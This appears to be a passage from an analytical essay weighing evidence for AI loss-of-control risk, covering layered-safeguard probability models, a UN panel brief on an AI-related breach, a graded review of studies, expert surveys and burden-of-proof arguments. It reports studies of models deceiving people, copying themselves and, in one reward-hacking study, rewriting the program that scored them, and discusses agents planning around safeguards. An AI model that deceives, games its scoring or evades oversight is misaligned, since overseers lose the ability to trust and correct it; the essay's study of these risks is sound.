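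Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this, because each percentage is the chance that a barrier holds after the earlier ones have failed. These percentages are hard to choose. In the example of the two futures, someone who had seen three barriers fail should conclude that there was almost certainly a race, and give the fourth a 79% chance of failing. People who casually assign 50% to each barrier are probably thinking about each one alone, so they underestimate the danger. People who assign 50% to each step of a chain can make the same mistake.

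The Hugging Face breach is a small example of safeguards failing together. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the breach. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as finding that the incident "exposed failures in several layers at once", namely network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

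OpenAI was responsible for all four layers, so one company's habits could weaken them all. Hugging Face had built its defences separately, and they did detect the attack. One incident can't establish a rule, but this is what we would expect if safeguards are more independent when different organisations run them. It is also a reason to assume that a company's overlapping precautions give less protection than the same number of independent ones.

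One barrier can even weaken another by succeeding. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, there might have been a ban. They suggest that people prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions, though not that people let accidents happen. They think the most useful near miss would be one that nobody could blame on an easily corrected mistake. The July breach doesn't fit that description well, because so many of OpenAI's mistakes were easy to correct.

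### Governance as one barrier among several

The claim that humans can govern AI mainly concerns two of the barriers. Governments might ban the most dangerous research, or companies and regulators might detect and disable a dangerous AI. Laws can also make developers spend more on alignment, but they can't make an alignment method work.

In the 50% case, if bans and oversight were both certain to fail, the chance of destruction would rise from about 6% to 25%. If both became 90% reliable, it would fall to 0.25%. On these assumptions, good governance makes the danger a hundred times smaller than no governance. But weak laws are not proof of coming catastrophe, because even if governance failed completely, the science might stall or the AI might turn out to be harmless.

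The obsolescence argument requires governance to be much more reliable, because the possibility of a technical plateau can't count as support for it. If the science stalls, the warnings will have failed for a reason unrelated to laws or safety tests. Someone who relies on governance alone to justify the strong optimist's risk estimate of one in ten thousand has to believe that governance will work 9,999 times out of 10,000.

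Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could ever be that reliable. They list regulations, human supervisors, shutdown switches and AI lie detectors among the safeguards that will sometimes fail. To keep the total risk below 5% over 3,000 years, people would have to hold the annual risk to about one in 58,000.

That calculation assumes the same risk every year, which is too pessimistic if people learn. A risk that starts at 1% and halves each year adds up to only about 2%, however long it continues. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI will keep gaining new abilities, and that each may open a dangerous period before safety catches up. This is a strong reply if AI improves indefinitely. If its progress eventually slows, there may be only a few such periods, and most of the total risk would fall within them.

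They also give a simpler test for anyone inclined to dismiss the risk. Suppose there is at most an 80% chance that the science stalls or humanity bans the research. To believe that the risk of destruction is under 5%, someone must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save humanity if neither happens. Many careful people may have that confidence, but they should know that their low estimate depends on it.

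### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues tried to grade the evidence in their October 2026 review of studies on loss of control. Three reviewers separately scored each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of that property, and produced results that would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

The overall grade, "weakly plausible", means that the evidence is weak, not that the risk is unlikely. A murder case that rests on one short-sighted witness is also weak, but the defendant may still be guilty.

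Of the individual properties graded, deception had the broadest support, but the evidence for it was still weak. Of seven assessments, four pointed weakly towards it, one pointed weakly against it, and two were too flawed to count for much. Most of the experiments used instructions or set-ups that pushed the models towards deception, so they don't show how often models would deceive people unprompted.

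For the ability of AI to copy itself and survive elsewhere, there were two studies, and they disagreed. The reviewers called this property "speculative".

In a more troubling study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that became easier and easier to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the program that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but more training did not get rid of it.

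The grades also depend on how strict the reviewers are. They estimate that a stricter reader would call six of the eight properties speculative, while a more generous one would call both deception and the ability to act independently "highly plausible". They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but the evidence still came out weak. All three reviewers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. That may have raised the grades, but they still aren't very high.

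The reviewers refused to combine the grades into an overall estimate. The properties are thought to be necessary for loss of control, but nobody knows whether having all of them would be sufficient, or how much each makes the others more dangerous. The chain of five steps and the four barriers are so sensitive to assumptions because the same information is missing. Until someone supplies it, a precise probability of loss of control depends more on its author's assumptions than on evidence about AI.

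By 2026 there was some evidence for the fear, though the experimental evidence was still weak. The review leaves open whether loss of control is probable.

### What scientists agree on

On 21 September 2026, the UN panel released its brief on the breach. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were now present together in a real system.

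The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it doesn't predict such an event, "nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence" that AI will remain controllable. This is the right way to handle a gap in the evidence, but few people on either side do it.

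The statement is less careful when it calls the traditional model of safeguarding AI "unravelling". It also says the default interpretation of the breach is that people overlooked basic security, so the breach is weak evidence that safeguards fail when companies use them. The panel makes a better argument when it asks whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

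*UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that several members objected on the same day to the apocalyptic language some AI researchers use. Joelle Barral called investing in fear "not that helpful". Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which sells AI, but Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, made a similar complaint about a debate that presents the danger as either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the latter.

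Surveys show how wide the disagreement is, but they can't settle it. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. When it asked about the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second median should not have been higher than the first.

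The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it doesn't reliably measure how large the danger is. It is also three years old, and researchers who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Smaller polls are even weaker evidence. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no, but replacing one of them could have reversed the majority.

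The 2025 International AI Safety Report gave no average. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, the report found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. Hinton, whose own estimate people often quote, told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

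Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If it were impossible for some well-understood reason, as a perpetual motion machine is, most experts would know the reason and agree. Their disagreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that someone has shown there is no danger, though it doesn't show that the danger is large.

### Who has to prove what

In criminal trials and drug approval, societies already assign the burden of proof according to which error is worse. A prosecutor must prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is a terrible mistake. A drug company must show that its drug is safe before selling it because the company's mistakes would otherwise harm patients.

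A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose that the precaution removes half the risk, and that the disaster would be 1,000 times as costly as the precaution. It then pays for itself if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening. The moderate optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' table should take it, and the strong optimist shouldn't. If the disaster is a million times as costly, even the strong optimist should take it.

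For extinction, L is enormous, and Krueger (2026) argues that reducing the risk should be an overriding priority, since all other efforts to make society resilient are pointless if humanity goes extinct. But this argument applies to any extinction risk, and if the size of the loss were enough by itself, every imaginable danger of this kind would justify any sacrifice. Uuk and colleagues point out that a society that tried to guard against all of them would exhaust its resources. There has to be some evidence that a danger is real before its size can justify giving it overriding priority, and there is now some evidence that the danger from AI is real.

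C can be very large too. In a 2023 essay, a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, calls developing the technology a "moral obligation" and expects it to be at least as important as electricity. The firm would profit if people agreed. Still, if AI finds treatments for serious diseases, patients who can't wait would die because of a delay, and their deaths would be irreversible too.

Restriction also gives power to whoever enforces it. A lasting worldwide ban would require an enforcer able to inspect every large data centre and punish violators. Cappelen and colleagues mention that leaders might ban advanced AI to entrench their own authority. If such a regime became permanent, humanity would have lost its power over its own future, which is an existential catastrophe even if no AI caused it.

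Excessive precautions can do harm that lasts generations, but people can eventually repeal a law or overthrow a government, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. This difference justifies some precautions on weak evidence, but those that are hard to undo need strong evidence.

Weak evidence is enough to justify requiring independent tests, incident reports and monitoring, because they cost little compared with what companies spend on AI and people can easily drop them if the danger proves imaginary. A pause of some months needs stronger evidence because it delays real benefits, and a permanent ban enforced by emergency powers needs far stronger evidence than anyone had produced by December 2026. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better tests, which would be useful whichever side is right.

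The same standard applies to sceptics. They need little evidence to say that existential risk from AI is a lower priority than pandemics, since that claim leaves the safeguards in place, but they need a lot to say that there is no longer any reason for concern. People who believed that could reasonably stop funding the safeguards, including those that may be keeping them safe.
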